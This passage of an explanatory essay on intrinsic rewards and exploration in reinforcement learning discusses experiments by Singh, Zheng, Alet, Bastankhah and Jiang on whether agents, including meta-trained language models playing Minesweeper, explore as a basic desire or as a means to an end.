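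A second experiment put a bird at one end of three corridors, with a worm at the far end of one of them. The bird couldn't see the worm until it reached it, and each time it ate one, another appeared in a different corridor. These are the average numbers of worms eaten in 10,000 steps:

| What the bird learned from | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Reward for eating only | 1.1 |
| No reward (random movement) | 60.5 |
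| Best mixture of eating and trying actions not taken recently | 408.7 |

The bird with a reward for eating did so badly because its world model was too simple, predicting worms where the bird had found them before, regardless of where it had just looked. The best mixture weighted the exploration bonus at 0.989 and eating at 0.147. Singh and colleagues conclude that a major function of intrinsic rewards is to make up for an agent's limitations. A bird that could work out where the next worm might be would explore the corridors just to eat, but this one did better with a separate reward for exploring.

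If the bird wants to explore, its desire is basic, even though evolution selected the reward because exploring led to food. Hunger similarly evolved because animals that ate left more descendants, but a hungry child doesn't want soup in order to have descendants. The same is true of bonuses that people design. Burda and colleagues added their bonus because new rooms tend to lead to points, but the agent needn't share that reason.

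### Learned rewards and searched algorithms

Trying thousands of reward functions one by one is slow. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) instead trained a neural network to produce the reward. The network takes the agent's whole history in its current life as input and outputs a reward. The agent starts each life untrained and learns only from these rewards, while an outer process adjusts the network to increase the task reward the agent collects over its whole life. In one task, the agent had 200 episodes to find and revisit an invisible goal that stayed in the same place. The ideal reward function would encourage it to visit new places until it found the goal, and then to return there. Zheng and colleagues found that this training can produce rewards for seeking information when the information is useful.

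An agent with such a reward would stop exploring once it found the goal, as if exploring had been a means to it. But the network would have decided when exploration was useful. If an engineer kept rewarding the agent for reaching new places after it had found the goal, it would learn to keep exploring. To tell a derived desire from a basic one, we have to find out which part of the system stopped the exploration, not only whether it stopped at the right time.

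Zheng and colleagues distinguish a reward function, which captures what an agent should strive for, from a policy, which captures how to behave. In their experiments, learned rewards still worked for new kinds of agents and in environments where actions had different effects, while learned policies transferred poorly. A desire should likewise survive a change in the means of satisfying it. This suggests a weakness in the case for attributing desires to meta-trained agents, because their exploration is stored in a policy. If someone rewired the controls, an agent that had never trained with changing controls might press the wrong buttons and be unable to recover.

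In *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms* (2020), Alet, Schneider and colleagues searched for the program that calculates the bonus. They suggest that curiosity is a mechanism that evolution found, because exploring early in life has benefits later. Their programs combined up to seven components, such as neural networks, memories of recent events and measures of distance, enough to express both Pathak's prediction-error bonus and random network distillation. To save time, the search tried tens of thousands of programs in simple environments and only the promising ones in harder ones. It found two new algorithms that did at least as well as published ones in tasks ranging from navigating a grid to controlling simulated walking robots.

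Alet and colleagues think one of the two programs is so complicated that people would have been unlikely to discover it. The purpose of a hand-designed bonus at least suggests what the agent might want, such as novelty or learning. A program found by search was selected only because agents that used it earned more task reward, and it may reward something that has no name.

### Searching for one goal

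The agent that Bastankhah and colleagues gave a goal but no reward also seems to explore only to reach its goal, heading for places that resemble the goal until it has searched them. But they prove that, under certain assumptions, it behaves as if it received a reward for being in such places. The agent can therefore be described as having a bonus, even though nobody programmed one. To see what attracts it, they altered the representations. When they made a patch in one room permanently look like the goal, the agent often detoured through it, even on trips that ended at the real goal. When they gave a whole room the opposite representation, the agent avoided the room and found other routes.

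The detours don't show that the agent wants things that look like its goal, because the researchers had prevented it from learning that the patch was not the goal. A woman searching for her lost cat will also cross the street for every similar cat if she can't learn to tell them apart. The agent's behavior when the goal doesn't exist is more informative. In a simplified version of the program, the agent explored the whole maze until no place resembled the goal any longer and then wandered at random, so its exploration had a direction only while there were still places where the goal might be.

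### Language models with several attempts

Researchers have recently applied meta-learning to language models. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on tasks that it could attempt up to three times. After a failed attempt, the model wrote a note on what had gone wrong and started again from the same position. Training counted a success on the second attempt as worth 0.6 of a success on the first, and a success on the third as worth 0.36. These are the results for Minesweeper, in which a player has to uncover the safe squares of a board without hitting a mine:

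| Training | Solved in 1 attempt | Within 2 | Within 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary reinforcement learning | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| Meta-learning over three attempts | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |

The meta-trained model did worse than the other model at first and much better later, as one would expect if it used its first attempt partly to gather information. By the measure used in training, the later gains outweighed the early loss, since its results come to about 0.60 per board and the other model's to about 0.54. Writing notes was not enough by itself, as an untrained model that reflected on its failures solved only 9.8% of boards within three attempts.

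The meta-trained model's weak start may simply reflect less practice at first attempts. Both methods used 24 attempts per board in each round of training, but at most eight of the meta-trained model's were first attempts. Jiang and colleagues also found that its attempts were more varied than those of the ordinarily trained model, but less varied than before any training. Meta-learning may therefore have preserved some of the model's original variety without teaching it to explore. The model also improved over three attempts at Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which the player can see everything from the start, so some of the benefit must come from learning from mistakes rather than from uncovering hidden facts.

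Other researchers have extended the approach to games in which a player can also explore how its opponents behave. *MAGE* (2026) reports that a model trained over several rounds adapted well to opponents it had never faced.

An experiment would help to show whether such models explore as a means to an end. Researchers could train a model on boards that allow different numbers of attempts, announcing the number at the start, and then test it on boards that allow only one. If it explores for the sake of later attempts, it should try to win immediately. They could also let it continue after a win and uncover the remaining mines if it agreed to lose a few points. A model that agreed on board after board would be giving up points for information it could no longer use.
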